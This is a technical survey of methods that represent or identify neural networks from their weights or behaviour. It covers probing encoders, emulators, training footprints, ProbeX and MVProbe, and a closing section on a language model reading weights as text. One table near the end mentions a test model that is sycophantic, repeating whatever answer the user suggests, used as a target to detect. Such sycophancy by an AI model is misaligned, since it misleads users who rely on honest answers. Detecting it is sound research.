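Computing the statistics over finer divisions of the network seems to make little difference. In the first version of the paper, Herrmann and colleagues described statistics that pooled the four parts of each LSTM layer, which gave three groups of seven numbers per layer instead of twelve groups. The losses were 0.048 on the languages and 0.041 on the digits, close to those in the final version. This comparison is uncertain because, as noted earlier, the encoder's parameter count suggests that the final version may also have pooled the four parts.

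Small differences in loss can correspond to large differences in behaviour, because most letters in a string are the same whatever the offsets are. After ten *a*'s and two *b*'s, for example, the next letter is *b* in all 216 languages. The offsets matter only near the places where a run could end. When Herrmann and colleagues compared how often each emulator and its original generated correct strings, only the emulator that used vectors from interactive probing imitated its original effectively. The emulators that used fixed probing or the parameter transformer did better on the training networks than on new ones, even though training had stopped at the lowest validation loss.

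Plots of the representations are consistent with this. The vectors from interactive probing, reduced to two dimensions, form one cluster per language, and within each cluster the networks' accuracy changes gradually from one side to the other. The digit networks are ordered by angle. In a similar plot made directly from the weights, the networks for any one language are scattered over the whole area. However, the two kinds of plot use different reduction methods, and the raw weights also differ in the arbitrary numbering of the neurons, so some scatter is inevitable.

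#### What interactive probing learned to ask

The learned probes resemble the strategy of the interrogator described earlier, which builds a string letter by letter from the answers. Herrmann and colleagues trained encoders with a single probing sequence and looked at what they submitted to a network for the language with offsets −3, −1 and 1. Encoders with 12, 22 or 42 steps had learned to submit strings from that language. Seven steps were too few for meaningful probes, and the shortest string in this language, *aaaccdddd*, has nine letters. Twelve steps are too few for some other languages, such as the one with offsets −3, 2 and 2, whose shortest string has 13 letters. The main experiment used 22 steps, which is enough for every language in the zoo.

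Interactive probing was also difficult to train. Its confidence interval on the formal languages runs from 0.008 to 0.022 and overlaps with the interval for fixed probing. The best of the 15 seeds reached a very low loss with only one sequence, so a single sequence can be enough. Using more sequences in parallel produced good results more reliably, but sequences longer than necessary sometimes made training less stable.

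### A good classifier from an uninformative vector

The parameter transformer had the worst emulation loss on the digits, yet its emulator classified them accurately, even when it was supposed to imitate a network that classified them badly. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that the encoder had not learned informative vectors, and that the emulator had instead become a general classifier for digits at any angle.

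The loss function makes this outcome likely. If the vector carries no information, the emulator has to give one answer $q$ that suits many networks at once. For $N$ networks that assign option $k$ the probabilities $p_k^{(1)}, \dots, p_k^{(N)}$, the answer with the lowest average loss is their geometric mean, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1:

$$q_k \propto \left(\prod_{i=1}^{N} p_k^{(i)}\right)^{1/N}.$$

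Suppose one network assigns a probability of 91% to the correct digit and 1% to each of the other nine, while an untrained network assigns 10% to all ten. The emulator's best compromise is to assign 50.5% to the correct digit and 5.5% to each of the others. This counts as a correct classification, although it matches neither network's probabilities. Untrained networks flatten the emulator's probabilities but don't change which digit has the highest one.

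An emulator's accuracy is therefore poor evidence that its vector is informative. The emulation loss is a better guide, but even a low loss is not conclusive. Herrmann and colleagues call accurate emulation necessary but not sufficient for a good representation, because the networks in a zoo may differ only superficially.

### Identifying the task

In the second phase, Herrmann and colleagues froze the trained encoders and trained a small feedforward network to predict properties of each LSTM from its 16 numbers. The language predictor predicts one of six values for each of the three offsets, and the digit predictor outputs the angle as a single number. For comparison, they trained each encoder from scratch together with its predictor, using only the labels.

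On the held-out languages, interactive probing with pre-training on imitation identified the task significantly better than any other combination of encoder and training method. On the held-out angles, both probing encoders did better than the four that read the weights. Without pre-training, fixed probing did best on the digits and interactive probing did worse. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that the labels alone provide too little feedback for the encoder to learn good probes. This is plausible because imitation gives a set of probabilities to match at every step of every rollout, whereas the label is one number per network.

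The paper shows these results in charts and gives no numbers in the text. Its abstract describes the probing encoders' advantage on task prediction as "clear superiority", but its discussion says the full results do not definitively favour any one design. DWSNet gave the most consistent results for the digit networks' other properties, which were accuracy, the number of training steps and the generalisation gap (the difference between performance on training data and on new data). Layer-wise statistics also did well on such properties when trained on the labels, which agrees with what Unterthiner and colleagues had found for accuracy. The ranking of encoders therefore depends on the property, and the methods that read weights trailed the probing encoders most clearly on task prediction.

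Herrmann and colleagues also measured the correlation between emulation loss and prediction loss across all encoders and seeds. For the language task, it was 0.985 on the validation set and 0.987 on the held-out set, but it was only about 0.5 for predicting the language networks' accuracy. For the digit task, it was 0.864 on the validation set but 0.521 on the held-out set.

The correlation for the languages is nearly perfect because the three offsets that an emulator needs are also what the predictor has to output. An encoder that supports good imitation has already extracted the label, so task identification is hardly an independent check on the representations from the first phase. The correlation also pools six designs with 15 seeds each, so much of it may come from the gap between designs that captured the offsets and designs that didn't. The lower correlation for the held-out angles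 fits the suggestion that a digit emulator can work without information about the angle, though Herrmann and colleagues point out that moderate emulation may be enough for good prediction.

### How new the held-out tasks were

Herrmann and colleagues kept the held-out tasks out of the encoders' pre-training but included half of the out-of-distribution set in every predictor's training data. They wanted to test how well the encoder generalises rather than how well the predictor does. They don't say how they chose that half. If they assigned whole networks at random, each test network would have, on average, about 2.3 other networks for the same language in the half used for training. The chance of having none would be roughly $e^{-2.3}$, or 10%, so for about nine in ten test networks, the predictor would have trained on labelled examples of the same language.

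The experiment therefore tests whether a frozen encoder gives usable vectors for networks whose tasks were missing from its own training. This is generalisation, but it is easier than naming a task for which neither the encoder nor the predictor has seen an example. The setup also favoured the encoders trained from scratch, since they too trained on half of the held-out networks. Interactive probing with pre-training still beat them on the languages, which makes the result stronger.

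If the data was split by checkpoint instead of by network, checkpoints from the same training run could have ended up in both the labelled set and the test set. An encoder that reads weights might then recognise a test checkpoint by its resemblance to a labelled one. There is some reason for concern with the digit networks, because the nine checkpoints from each run form a small cluster in the plot of their raw weights.

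The checkpoints from step 0, whose random weights carry no information about the task, lower the best possible score. The paper mentions no step that removes them before task prediction. If they make up one ninth of the test data, the highest share of languages that any method could expect to identify is

$$\frac{8}{9} + \frac{1}{9}\cdot\frac{1}{216} \approx 88.9\%.$$

The limit is the same for every encoder, so it doesn't affect their ranking unless copies of the same run appear on both sides of the split.

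The angle labels cause a different problem. A network trained on images rotated by 1 degree computes nearly the same function as one trained on images rotated by 359 degrees, but their labels are 358 apart. An encoder that represents the function well would place these networks close together, and a predictor that minimises the squared error of the angle could then make very large errors on them. The held-out range ends exactly where the labels wrap around. Predicting the sine and cosine of the angle would avoid this.

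### Could the input weights reveal the angle?

The claim that task identification demands an understanding of the function is harder to defend for the digits than for the languages, because the angle may leave a direct mark on the input weights. Each gate of each first-layer neuron has 16 input weights, one per pixel of a tile. In plain gradient descent, one training step on an image changes the matrix of input weights by

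$$\Delta W^{hx} = -\eta \sum_t \delta^{(t)} \big(x^{(t)}\big)^\top,$$

where $x^{(t)}$ is the tile at step $t$, and $\delta^{(t)}$ is a vector with one number per neuron, giving how the loss would change if that neuron's summed input rose slightly. Every neuron's 16 weights therefore change by a weighted sum of tiles. The optimiser in the experiment, AdamW, rescales the change for each weight separately, but the tiles still shape the result.

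Upright strokes are common in handwritten digits, and a rotation by 90 degrees makes them horizontal. The patterns in the input weights may rotate with the strokes. If so, a predictor could estimate the angle from the 2,048 input weights, without information on how the network combines the tiles or recognises a digit. Such a predictor might not distinguish 30 degrees from 210, because half a turn leaves a stroke's orientation unchanged. Layer-wise statistics would not capture the pattern, since they do not record which weight belongs to which pixel.

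Herrmann and colleagues report no test of this kind, so it remains a possibility. A simple experiment would be to train one predictor on the input weights only and another on the recurrent weights only, and compare them with the encoders that receive all the weights. The probing encoders didn't use such traces directly, because they receive only outputs. Their success shows that the angle can be recovered from behaviour, but not that this is the only way to recover it.

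### Other encoders trained on behaviour

No independent group appears to have repeated the 2024 experiment, although the code and both zoos are public. Several groups have used behaviour as a training signal in other settings.

Cotler, Tai and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Populations of Neural Networks via Dynamical Model Embedding*, trained a single network to imitate a whole collection without using an encoder. Their method, DYNAMO, assigns each network in the collection its own vector, usually also of 16 numbers, and adjusts these vectors by gradient descent together with the imitating network. For network $n$, the loss is

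$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\big\lVert V_n(\tilde h_t) - h_t\big\rVert^2 + \lambda\, d(\tilde y_t, y_t)\Big).$$

Here $h_t$ and $y_t$ are the hidden state and output of the original network, $\tilde h_t$ and $\tilde y_t$ are those of the imitation, and $d$ measures the difference between outputs. $V_n$ is a learned map between the two hidden states, so the imitation doesn't have to number its neurons in the same way as the original. This criterion is stricter than the one in the 2024 experiment because the imitation has to match the original network's hidden states as well as its outputs.

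When Cotler and colleagues applied DYNAMO to recurrent networks that classify text, the vectors formed separate clusters for different tasks, architectures and amounts of training data. The separation by task is less informative than the other two, because there were only two tasks, judging film reviews and sorting news articles, and the imitating network ran on reviews for one group and on news for the other. The networks compared by architecture and amount of training data all had the same task. For a collection of image classifiers, the vectors reflected the amount of training data only when the loss included the outputs.

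The vectors also describe working networks that were not in the collection. Cotler and colleagues searched among these networks using a small set of labelled reviews and found one that classified 86.4% of test reviews correctly, compared with 80.3% for the best original network. But without an encoder, DYNAMO cannot compute a vector directly from a new network's weights. It has to fit one by running the network and its imitation side by side.

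Meynent, Melev and colleagues (2025), in *Structure Is Not Enough*, added behaviour to the training of weight autoencoders, which compress a network's weights and then reconstruct them. These usually learn by minimising the distance between the original weights $\theta$ and the reconstruction $\hat\theta$. The reconstructed weights can be close to the originals and still perform much worse. The additional loss compares the outputs of the two networks on 256 images per batch. For small differences $\Delta\theta = \hat\theta - \theta$, it is approximately proportional to

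$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big\lVert J(x_i)\,\Delta\theta \big\rVert^2,$$

where the matrix $J(x_i)$ contains the effect of a slight change in each weight on the outputs for image $x_i$. An error in a weight with little influence on the outputs then costs almost nothing, while an error in an influential weight costs a lot. The distance between weights treats both alike.

The table shows the accuracy of the best network in three zoos of 1,200 image classifiers each, and of the best reconstruction with and without the behavioural loss.

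| Zoo | Best original | Best reconstruction, weights only | Best reconstruction, weights and behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 91.0% | 74.5% | 90.4% |
| Objects | 70.1% | 51.2% | 69.5% |
| Satellite images | 88.5% | 68.6% | 87.7% |

Meynent and colleagues found behaviour useful only in combination with the weights. Their autoencoders trained on behaviour without the weight loss produced the networks that agreed least with the originals, possibly because the approximation above holds only near the original weights, and the weight loss keeps the reconstruction there. The 2024 emulators avoided this difficulty because they had to produce only outputs, not weights. The reconstructed networks also tended to be more accurate than the originals, much as the digit emulator classified well while imitating poor networks. Meynent and colleagues suspect that good networks were over-represented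 in their zoos.

All the networks in each of these zoos were trained on the same data, so the experiment doesn't directly test task identification, but it adds to Dräger's evidence that distance in weight space is a poor measure of functional similarity. *Generative Adaptation of Dynamics to Environmental Shifts via Weight-space Diffusion* (2025) uses a similar loss for the same reason. *SWAT-NN* (2025) also treats its autoencoder as a way to represent functions and doesn't require exact reconstruction, although its imitations of networks with several hidden layers were noticeably less accurate.

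Behavioural training depends on the choice of inputs. Meynent and colleagues warn that inputs unlike the training data would make an autoencoder match behaviour that training never determined, and that it might then match the behaviour that matters less well. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) makes the more general objection that two networks which behave alike on the tested inputs may behave differently on others. The language emulators of 2024 learned from strings generated by the networks themselves. For a well-trained network, almost all of these strings are valid, so two networks that generate the same language but respond differently to an impossible string such as *ba* could have the same representation without increasing the loss.

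## When the task shows without a grasp of the function

Networks that compute different functions can have the same summary statistics, but this doesn't mean that networks trained on different tasks usually do. Suppose half the networks in a zoo learned task A and half learned task B. Let $P_A(s)$ and $P_B(s)$ be the shares of each half that have the statistics $s$. The best predictor that receives only $s$ always picks the task with the larger share, so its accuracy is

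$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{4}\sum_s \big|P_A(s) - P_B(s)\big|.$$

If the two halves have no statistics in common, this comes to 100%, and one can name the task without knowing how the weights are arranged.

Training can make the two halves differ in ways that have little to do with what the networks compute. A training footprint is a trace that the data or training recipe leaves in the weights, which someone can read without knowing the network's function. Several experiments have identified tasks from weights alone, and footprints could explain much of their success.

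### Naming a dataset from a few thousand weights

Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues (2020) ran the first large experiment of this kind in *Classifying the classifier*. They trained about 16,000 convolutional networks with randomly chosen settings for each, including the dataset, the optimiser, the activation function and the method for choosing initial weights. The five datasets were handwritten digits, clothing, house numbers and two collections of colour photographs. About 13,000 of the networks also varied in architecture, while the other 3,000 shared one.

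They then trained classifiers to identify each setting from the weights. Some received only 5,000 consecutive weights from a random place in the network, about 5% of the total on average. These classifiers still performed well compared with those that received every weight. The initialisation method was the easiest setting to recognise from such a fragment, easier than the dataset. Eilertsen and colleagues give the accuracies only in charts.

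For the 3,000 networks with a common architecture, a linear classifier based on 480 statistics came close to the best deep classifier at identifying the training dataset. The statistics describe the distribution of each type of weight in each layer and the differences between neighbouring weights. The most useful statistics for identifying the dataset were the extreme differences within the first layer's filters. A filter with large jumps between neighbouring weights responds strongly to edges, so these statistics probably reflect how sharp the edges in the training images were. They contain no information about how the later layers use those edges.

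These differences depend on the order of the weights, but statistics that ignore order still carry much of the information. In their 2024 follow-up, Eilertsen and colleagues found that a linear classifier could identify a network's dataset and training settings from histograms of successive stretches of its weights.

The digit and clothing pictures are grey, and Eilertsen and colleagues copied each one into the red, green and blue channels. The three weights that multiply the same pixel in the three channels therefore receive the same gradient at every step, at least in networks trained without random image alterations, so the differences between these weights stay the same throughout training. Training on colour photographs changes these differences. A classifier could use this to separate grey datasets from colour ones, though it is unknown whether any did.

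A correct answer in this experiment can therefore come from what the training images look like. Ahmed (2026) likewise warns in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* that correctly guessing the dataset is not in itself evidence of understanding the weights.

### Recurrent networks that imitate machines

A harder test uses tasks whose inputs look alike. In *MLDS*, Clemens (2021) used volunteers' home computers to train tens of thousands of recurrent networks to imitate simple machines. The first group of networks, with 4,364 parameters each, imitates five machines that each have eight on/off inputs and eight outputs. The second group imitates altered versions of the same machines, which invert their next three outputs after a particular sequence of three commands. The third group consists of LSTMs with 136,846 parameters each, which imitate 100 randomly generated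 automata with 16 states and four input symbols each.

Clemens flattened each network's weights into a list and trained standard classifiers on 1,000 networks per task, without tuning them.

| Task to identify | Guessing | Naive Bayes | Decision tree | Random forest | Feedforward network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of 5 machines | 20% | 99% | 87% | 100% | 100% |
| One of 5 altered machines | 20% | 97% | 88% | 99% | 99% |
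| One of 100 automata | 1% | 23% | 3% | 5% | 46% |

#### What a naive Bayes classifier can use

The naive Bayes result is the most revealing, because this classifier considers each weight separately. For each task $k$ and each position $i$ in the list, it estimates how the weight $w_i$ is distributed among the training networks for that task. Given a new network, it computes

$$\text{score}(k) = \log p_k + \sum_i \log p(w_i \mid k),$$

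where $p_k$ is the share of training networks with task $k$, and picks the task with the highest score. No term involves two weights together, so the classifier can't use relations between weights.

The two-neuron networks from the earlier example show what this excludes. Each task has two versions, because its two rows can come in either order. The rows are $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$ for XOR, and $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ for the sum. If a zoo contains all four versions equally often, each weight is 1 in half of each task's networks and −1 in the other half. Naive Bayes can then do no better than guess, although comparing the two weights in one row would identify the task.

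Its 99% accuracy on the five machines therefore means that individual weights were informative, though they needn't have been very informative. Suppose the standard deviation of the weights were 5% larger for one machine than for another, with no other difference. A single weight would be almost useless for telling the two machines apart, but a classifier that knew both standard deviations could do so about 99% of the time by combining 4,364 independent weights.

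#### Did the networks share a starting point?

How to interpret this result also depends on the initial weights. If each network starts from its own random weights, the numbering of its hidden neurons is arbitrary, because training treats all the neurons in a layer alike. The weight from neuron 9 in one hidden layer to neuron 5 in the next then has the same distribution as any other weight between those layers. From these weights, naive Bayes can learn only that shared distribution, which is roughly what the layer-wise statistics describe. It can learn more only from weights attached to particular inputs or outputs, because the inputs and outputs have a fixed order.

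If all the networks start from the same weights, neuron 5 begins identically in each and may well end up with a similar role, so its position in the list is itself informative.

Clemens doesn't say whether the networks shared initial weights. The project's website, MLC@Home, says only that they have the same shape and differ in their weights. When Clemens reduced the raw weights to two dimensions, the networks for each automaton formed distinct clusters, which is some indirect evidence for a shared start. With independent starts, two networks for the same automaton should be almost as far apart as two for different automata, and the raw weights of the 2024 language networks showed no such clusters. But biases and output weights could also produce clusters, so the evidence is inconclusive.

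The networks are public, so anyone could check whether they had independent starts by averaging each recurrent weight over all the networks for one machine. If they did, the averages for different pairs of neurons in the same matrix should be equal apart from noise.

Naive Bayes could identify a network's task without knowing what function the network computes. When the networks were initialized independently, it succeeded mainly because of the distribution of weight values. When they shared an initialization, it could also compare each weight with a common reference point.

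Training length may also have helped. Each network trained until its loss fell below a fixed threshold, so harder machines took longer. The parity machine took so long that Clemens had only 1,000 networks for it, compared with 10,000 for each of the others. If longer training moves the weights further from their starting values, a classifier can recognise a machine by its difficulty. The random automata were all generated in the same way and probably differ less in difficulty, which may be one reason naive Bayes did worse on them. Even so, its 23% accuracy on them is far above the 1% expected from guessing.

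#### An alteration that left no visible trace

Clemens also trained classifiers to distinguish each original machine from its altered version. For three machines, naive Bayes was right 99% or 100% of the time. For the parity machine, the best of six classifiers reached 71%. For the SingleInvert machine, the six scored between 48% and 55%, where guessing gives 50%. With 400 test networks, chance can easily produce a five-point deviation, so none of the six classifiers clearly did better than guessing.

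The two versions of SingleInvert compute different functions, and someone who knew the three-command sequence could tell them apart by running each network on it. The difference must therefore be in the weights, but these classifiers found no feature that showed it.

#### Recognising a task that the network barely learned

Kurtenbach and Shamir (2025), in *An open dataset of neural networks for hypernetwork research*, give an example of a task that was easier to recognise than to perform. They trained 10,000 small convolutional networks with the same architecture and 91,481 parameters each. Each network had to pick out one of ten kinds of picture, such as churches or chain saws, from a mixture of all ten. Naive Bayes, the best classifier they tried, correctly identified the kind of picture for 72% of the networks, compared with 10% for guessing.

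Most of the networks were poor at their task. On average they found only 32% of the pictures they were meant to pick out, and the chain-saw networks found 7%. The chain-saw networks were still right about 90% of the time, but so would be a network that always answered "no", because about 90% of the pictures showed something else.

The naive Bayes classifier could often tell from the weights what a network was meant to find, even when the network mostly failed to find it. For six of the ten kinds, the networks found less than a third of their target pictures on average. The classifier misclassified 28% of all the test networks, the equivalent of 2.8 kinds. Even if every error fell on those six kinds, it would have been right about more than half of their networks.

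Kurtenbach and Shamir also found that the weight distributions differ between the ten groups, most of all in the output layer. They don't report whether the networks shared their initial weights, so their result has the same two possible explanations as Clemens's.

### Large models with a common ancestor

Developers make most public models by fine-tuning an existing model, which means continuing its training on new data. Horwitz, Cavia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning on Model Weights using Tree Experts*, call a group of models descended from one ancestor a model tree. Of the roughly 250,000 Hugging Face models whose ancestry they could determine, half belonged to 20 trees.

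One experiment tested the effect of shared starting weights on two groups of 500 small image-recognition networks. Each network learned to recognise 25 kinds of object, drawn at random from the same 50. In one group, every network started from the same weights, which had been through one round of training on other objects. In the other, each network started from its own random weights. A linear classifier then predicted, for each of the 50 kinds, whether a network had trained on it. It was right 84.4% of the time in the first group and 50.2% in the second, compared with 50% for guessing.

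The update rule for gradient descent explains this gap. Let $X_0$ be a weight matrix before fine-tuning and $X$ the same matrix afterwards. Each training example adds a small matrix to the weights, which depends on the activations that the example produces. If the examples of class $c$ add $D_c$ in total, then approximately

$$X = X_0 + \sum_{c\,\in\,\text{training classes}} D_c.$$

When all the networks share $X_0$, their neurons are numbered in the same way and they respond similarly to a given picture early in training. $D_c$ is then similar in every network that trained on class $c$, and a linear classifier can detect it. When each network has its own random start, $D_c$ is spread over the neurons differently in each one, so a linear classifier has no fixed pattern to detect.

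A linear classifier trained on 350 models from one tree was right 84.4% of the time on that tree. Its accuracy fell to 72.4% when Horwitz and colleagues added 1,050 models from three other trees to its training data.

*Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (2025) makes a similar comparison among four language models with 291 million parameters each, trained from two random seeds on two datasets. The embedding matrices, which turn pieces of text into vectors, were strongly similar in models with the same seed. When models shared a dataset but not a seed, their weights were not substantially correlated.

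#### Reading one layer with ProbeX

For large models, a linear classifier on a single layer can need more than 100 million parameters. Horwitz and colleagues designed a smaller encoder called ProbeX, which multiplies the layer's weight matrix by learned vectors $u_1, \dots, u_r$ and combines the results:

$$z_l = X u_l, \qquad e = \sum_{l=1}^{r} M_l\,\mathrm{relu}\big(V^\top z_l\big).$$

The matrices $V$ and $M_l$ are also learned, and a final layer turns $e$ into a prediction. Horwitz and colleagues call the vectors $u_l$ probes, but they pass through only one matrix, and the rest of the network never runs. ProbeX is therefore a mechanistic encoder in the terms of the 2024 paper.

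ProbeX was tested on Model Jungle, a benchmark of 14,000 fine-tuned models, 4,000 of which are image classifiers from four trees. One tree descends from a convolutional network, ResNet-101, and the other three from vision transformers (ViTs) that share an architecture but had different initial training. Each classifier was fine-tuned on 50 randomly chosen classes out of 100, and the encoder has to predict which 50. ProbeX was right for 70.5% to 88.5% of the classes, depending on the tree. Predictions from layer-wise statistics were right for 50.2% to 63.1%.

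#### Different matrices with the same responses

Heo, Seo and Yoo (2026), in *What Linear Probes Miss*, point out that ProbeX cannot distinguish all matrices. Put the probes side by side as the columns of a matrix $U$. If $Z$ is any matrix with $ZU = 0$, then

$$(X + Z)\,U = XU + ZU = XU,$$

so $X$ and $X + Z$ give identical responses. Such a $Z$ exists whenever there are fewer independent probes than columns in $X$. For a matrix with 768 columns, as in these vision transformers, 128 probes leave five sixths of the possible directions of change undetected.

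In the two-neuron networks, for example, the response to the single probe $(1,1)$ is the sum of each row. The XOR matrix, with rows $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$, gives 0 and 0. So does the matrix whose rows are both $(1,-1)$, although it computes $2\,\mathrm{relu}(x_1 - x_2)$ rather than XOR.

Heo and colleagues therefore built MVProbe, an encoder that also probes the columns, using $X^\top V$, the products between pairs of rows, using $XX^\top W$, and the products between pairs of columns, using $X^\top X Z$. $V$, $W$ and $Z$ are further sets of learned probes. In the example, the column probe $(1,1)$ distinguishes the two matrices because it gives 0 and 0 for XOR but 2 and −2 for the other matrix.

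The table shows the accuracy that Heo and colleagues measured on the four trees. MAE and DINO are methods of training a vision transformer without labels.

| Method | ResNet-101 | ViT trained with labels | MAE | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise statistics | 55.2% | 55.8% | 54.8% | 55.7% |
| ProbeX | 81.6% | 88.1% | 77.1% | 72.5% |
| ProbeX with four times as many probes | 87.2% | 90.3% | 77.3% | 73.3% |
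| MVProbe, $XU$ only | 90.4% | 89.1% | 78.4% | 74.2% |
| MVProbe | 92.2% | 92.3% | 81.6% | 78.3% |

The additional views account for only part of MVProbe's improvement over ProbeX. On ResNet-101, MVProbe with $XU$ alone is already 8.8 percentage points better than ProbeX, and the other three views add 1.8. The 8.8-point gain must come from other design changes, perhaps from rescaling each network's responses to a common range. On the three transformer trees, the additional views contribute most of the gain.

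#### Function or footprint?

The layer-wise statistics do little better than guessing on this benchmark, so ProbeX and MVProbe must be using the arrangement of the weights. This supports the second step of the argument in a setting with large, realistic models. It doesn't support the fourth step, that successfully identifying a network's task shows a grasp of its function.

Both encoders read a single layer. If someone replaced all the other layers of a fine-tuned classifier with random numbers, the classifier would stop working, but the encoders would return the same list of classes. Likewise, the classifiers that identified a dataset from 5,000 consecutive weights would give the same answer if the network's other weights were random. These methods detect how training changed one part of a network, but the network's function depends on all its parts together.

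The changes $D_c$ are part of what enables the intact model to recognise class $c$, so among models that work, their footprint is a reliable sign of the ability. That may be all that matters to someone searching a repository. But an encoder can learn which footprint accompanies which class without any information about what the changes do.

### Naming classes that the encoder has never seen

The other 10,000 models in Model Jungle are adapters for Stable Diffusion, a system that generates images from text. An adapter is a small set of added weights that changes a model's behaviour while the original weights stay fixed. Each adapter was trained on five to ten pictures of one kind of object. CLIP, a model that relates images to text, assigns a vector to the name of each object. Horwitz and colleagues trained ProbeX to turn an adapter's weights into a vector close to CLIP's vector for the object's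 name. They can then test ProbeX on new kinds of object by comparing its vector with CLIP's vector for each candidate name.

The first version of the test covers 200 kinds of object with 25 adapters each, and Horwitz and colleagues held out 30 of those kinds. The second covers 1,000 kinds with five adapters each, and they held out 150 of the kinds. The table combines the results from both papers for the held-out kinds.

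| Method | 30 held-out kinds | 150 held-out kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 3.3% | 0.7% |
| Layer-wise statistics, better of two versions | 14.7% | 4.5% |
| ProbeX, Horwitz and colleagues | 89.8% | 50.5% |
| ProbeX, Heo and colleagues | 94.0% | 52.4% |
| MVProbe | 95.5% | 98.0% |

This is strong evidence of generalisation. An encoder that had only memorised one pattern per class couldn't name a class whose pattern it had never seen. This encoder must have learned a relation between weight changes and meanings that extends to new objects.

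That relation may still be a footprint. Horwitz and colleagues suspect that the matching is possible because of Stable Diffusion's cross-attention layers, which bring the text into the image. Some matrices in these layers take the text prompt's vector as input, so each training step adds multiples of that vector to the matrix's rows. Stable Diffusion encodes prompts with a CLIP model, so if the training prompts named the object, the adapter would contain a trace of the name in a form related to CLIP's vectors. Reading that trace would require no information about the pictures that the adapter produces. Repeating the experiment with meaningless names in the prompts would test this explanation.

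In preliminary experiments, however, Horwitz and colleagues could match the weights of the image classifiers, which receive no text, to the names of familiar classes but not to those of new ones.

### Conditions for a valid test

Each of these experiments leaves open at least one way of identifying the task without using the function. Closing all of them takes five conditions:

1. **The same architecture and recipe.** If one task comes with a different optimiser or a longer training run, the encoder can recognise that instead. Assigning the recipe at random, as Eilertsen and colleagues did, serves the same purpose.
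2. **Independent initial weights.** With a shared start, each weight's position is informative, and an encoder can detect a task by comparing the weights with a common reference point.
3. **Tasks that differ only in their rule.** The inputs should come from the same distribution and the tasks should be about equally hard. Otherwise the weights may reveal what the data looked like or how difficult they were to learn.
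4. **Held-out tasks.** Testing on new networks for familiar tasks only shows that the encoder recognises patterns it has already seen with their labels.
5. **A baseline that uses only statistics.** Its accuracy shows how much of the result requires no information about the arrangement of the weights.

The third and fifth conditions can be met exactly, for example when a fully connected network classifies square images and the second task is the first with every image rotated by 90 degrees. The rotation only changes which input receives which pixel. If the initial weights are independent and identically distributed within each layer, training on the rotated images produces the same networks with the same probabilities, except that the columns of the first weight matrix are in a different order. The layer-wise statistics therefore have the same distribution for both tasks, and no predictor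 that uses only them can do better than guessing.

A predictor that uses individual weights could still succeed on this pair. For example, pixels near the edge of an image are often blank, so the weights attached to them hardly change. The baselines should therefore also include naive Bayes and, as suggested earlier for the rotated digits, a predictor limited to the input weights.

The table compares the experiments with the five conditions.

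| Experiment | Same or random recipe | Independent starts | Only the rule differs | Held-out tasks | Statistics-only baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eilertsen and colleagues, datasets | Yes | Mostly | No | No | Yes, nearly as good |
| Clemens, five machines | Except training length | Not stated | Unequal difficulty | No | No |
| Clemens, 100 automata | Except training length | Not stated | Yes | No | No |
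| Kurtenbach and Shamir, ten kinds of picture | Yes | Not stated | Nearly | No | No |
| Model Jungle, image classifiers | Yes | No | No | No | Yes, near guessing |
| Model Jungle, adapters | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes, far behind |

None of the experiments meets all five conditions, and those with the most impressive scores on large models depend on networks that start from the same weights. The 2024 language zoo comes closer because it uses one training recipe, random starting weights and a statistics baseline, but its predictors were trained on some networks from the held-out set.

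Clemens's random automata would suit a complete test because they all take the same inputs and differ only in the rule that links states and symbols. One would retrain the networks from recorded, independent initializations and keep 20 automata entirely out of the encoder's training. An encoder can't output a label it has never seen, so it would have to match each network to a description of its automaton, such as the table of transitions between states, much as ProbeX matches adapters to names. If it scored high on the 20 new automata while the baselines stayed near chance, the result would be difficult to explain by footprints alone.

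## Language models that read weights as text

The encoders discussed so far learned from hundreds or thousands of networks with known tasks. A general-purpose language model can attempt the same job without that preparation, because anyone can paste a network's weights into a prompt as rows of numbers. *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh et al., November 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI language model, can identify what a small network was trained to do from its weights in this form.

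A language model can take different shortcuts from an encoder. It has no labelled networks from the same zoo, so it can't learn that a certain standard deviation goes with a certain task. But its training data describes most public datasets, games and software libraries, and the prompt often explains what the network's inputs mean. A correct answer can therefore come partly from the prompt or from memory.

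### Which tests allowed code

Four of the eight experiments by Takehi and colleagues test whether Astra can tell what a trained network does from its weights. In the other four, Astra writes or edits weights, for example to build a network that plays a game. In *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, Honnibal (2026) objected that Astra had very different tools across the experiments. In two of the four reading experiments, Astra had only the printed numbers, and in the other two it could write Python code to analyse them.

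| Question | Weights | Code allowed | Network could run | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which game does the network play? | 17,253 | No | No | 4 of 4 |
| Which shape does it draw? | 23,824 | No | No | 3 of 3 |
| Which language did it learn? | 7.2 million | Yes | No | 6 of 6 |
| Which of two models is sycophantic? | 270 million each | Yes | No | 0 of 4 |
| The same, with attention patterns | 270 million each | Yes | Only to show attention | 3 of 3 pairs |

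The game networks play small versions of Breakout, Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway. The prompt didn't list possible games. The shape networks are diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture in many small steps. Astra correctly named the circle, square and triangle but drew all three as outlines, although the networks produce filled shapes.

The language networks are small transformers that predict the next character of Python code, English or Japanese written in Latin letters. Takehi and colleagues removed the layers that connect the network to particular characters and kept only the four middle blocks. Astra also identified each network's copying heads, the attention units that find an earlier occurrence of the current character and attend to the character that followed it. The sycophantic model in the last experiment repeats whatever answer the user suggests.

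These experiments ran few trials. Maier (2026) notes in *Weight-Space Programming* that some of the findings rest on three or four correct answers, though Takehi and colleagues released complete logs. Several groups repeated the experiments within days.

### Why the input layer gives so much away

Each game network receives a board of 10 by 10 cells in five channels, which makes 500 inputs. The prompt labels the channels as the agent, moving objects, reward targets, obstacles and the previous frame. Every input connects to 32 hidden neurons, so the first layer has 16,000 of the network's 17,253 weights, or 93%. Each of these 16,000 weights connects to a known cell in a labeled channel.

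Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, turned this layer into pictures with three lines of code. For the cell in row $r$ and column $s$ of channel $c$, the code combines the 32 outgoing weights into one number,

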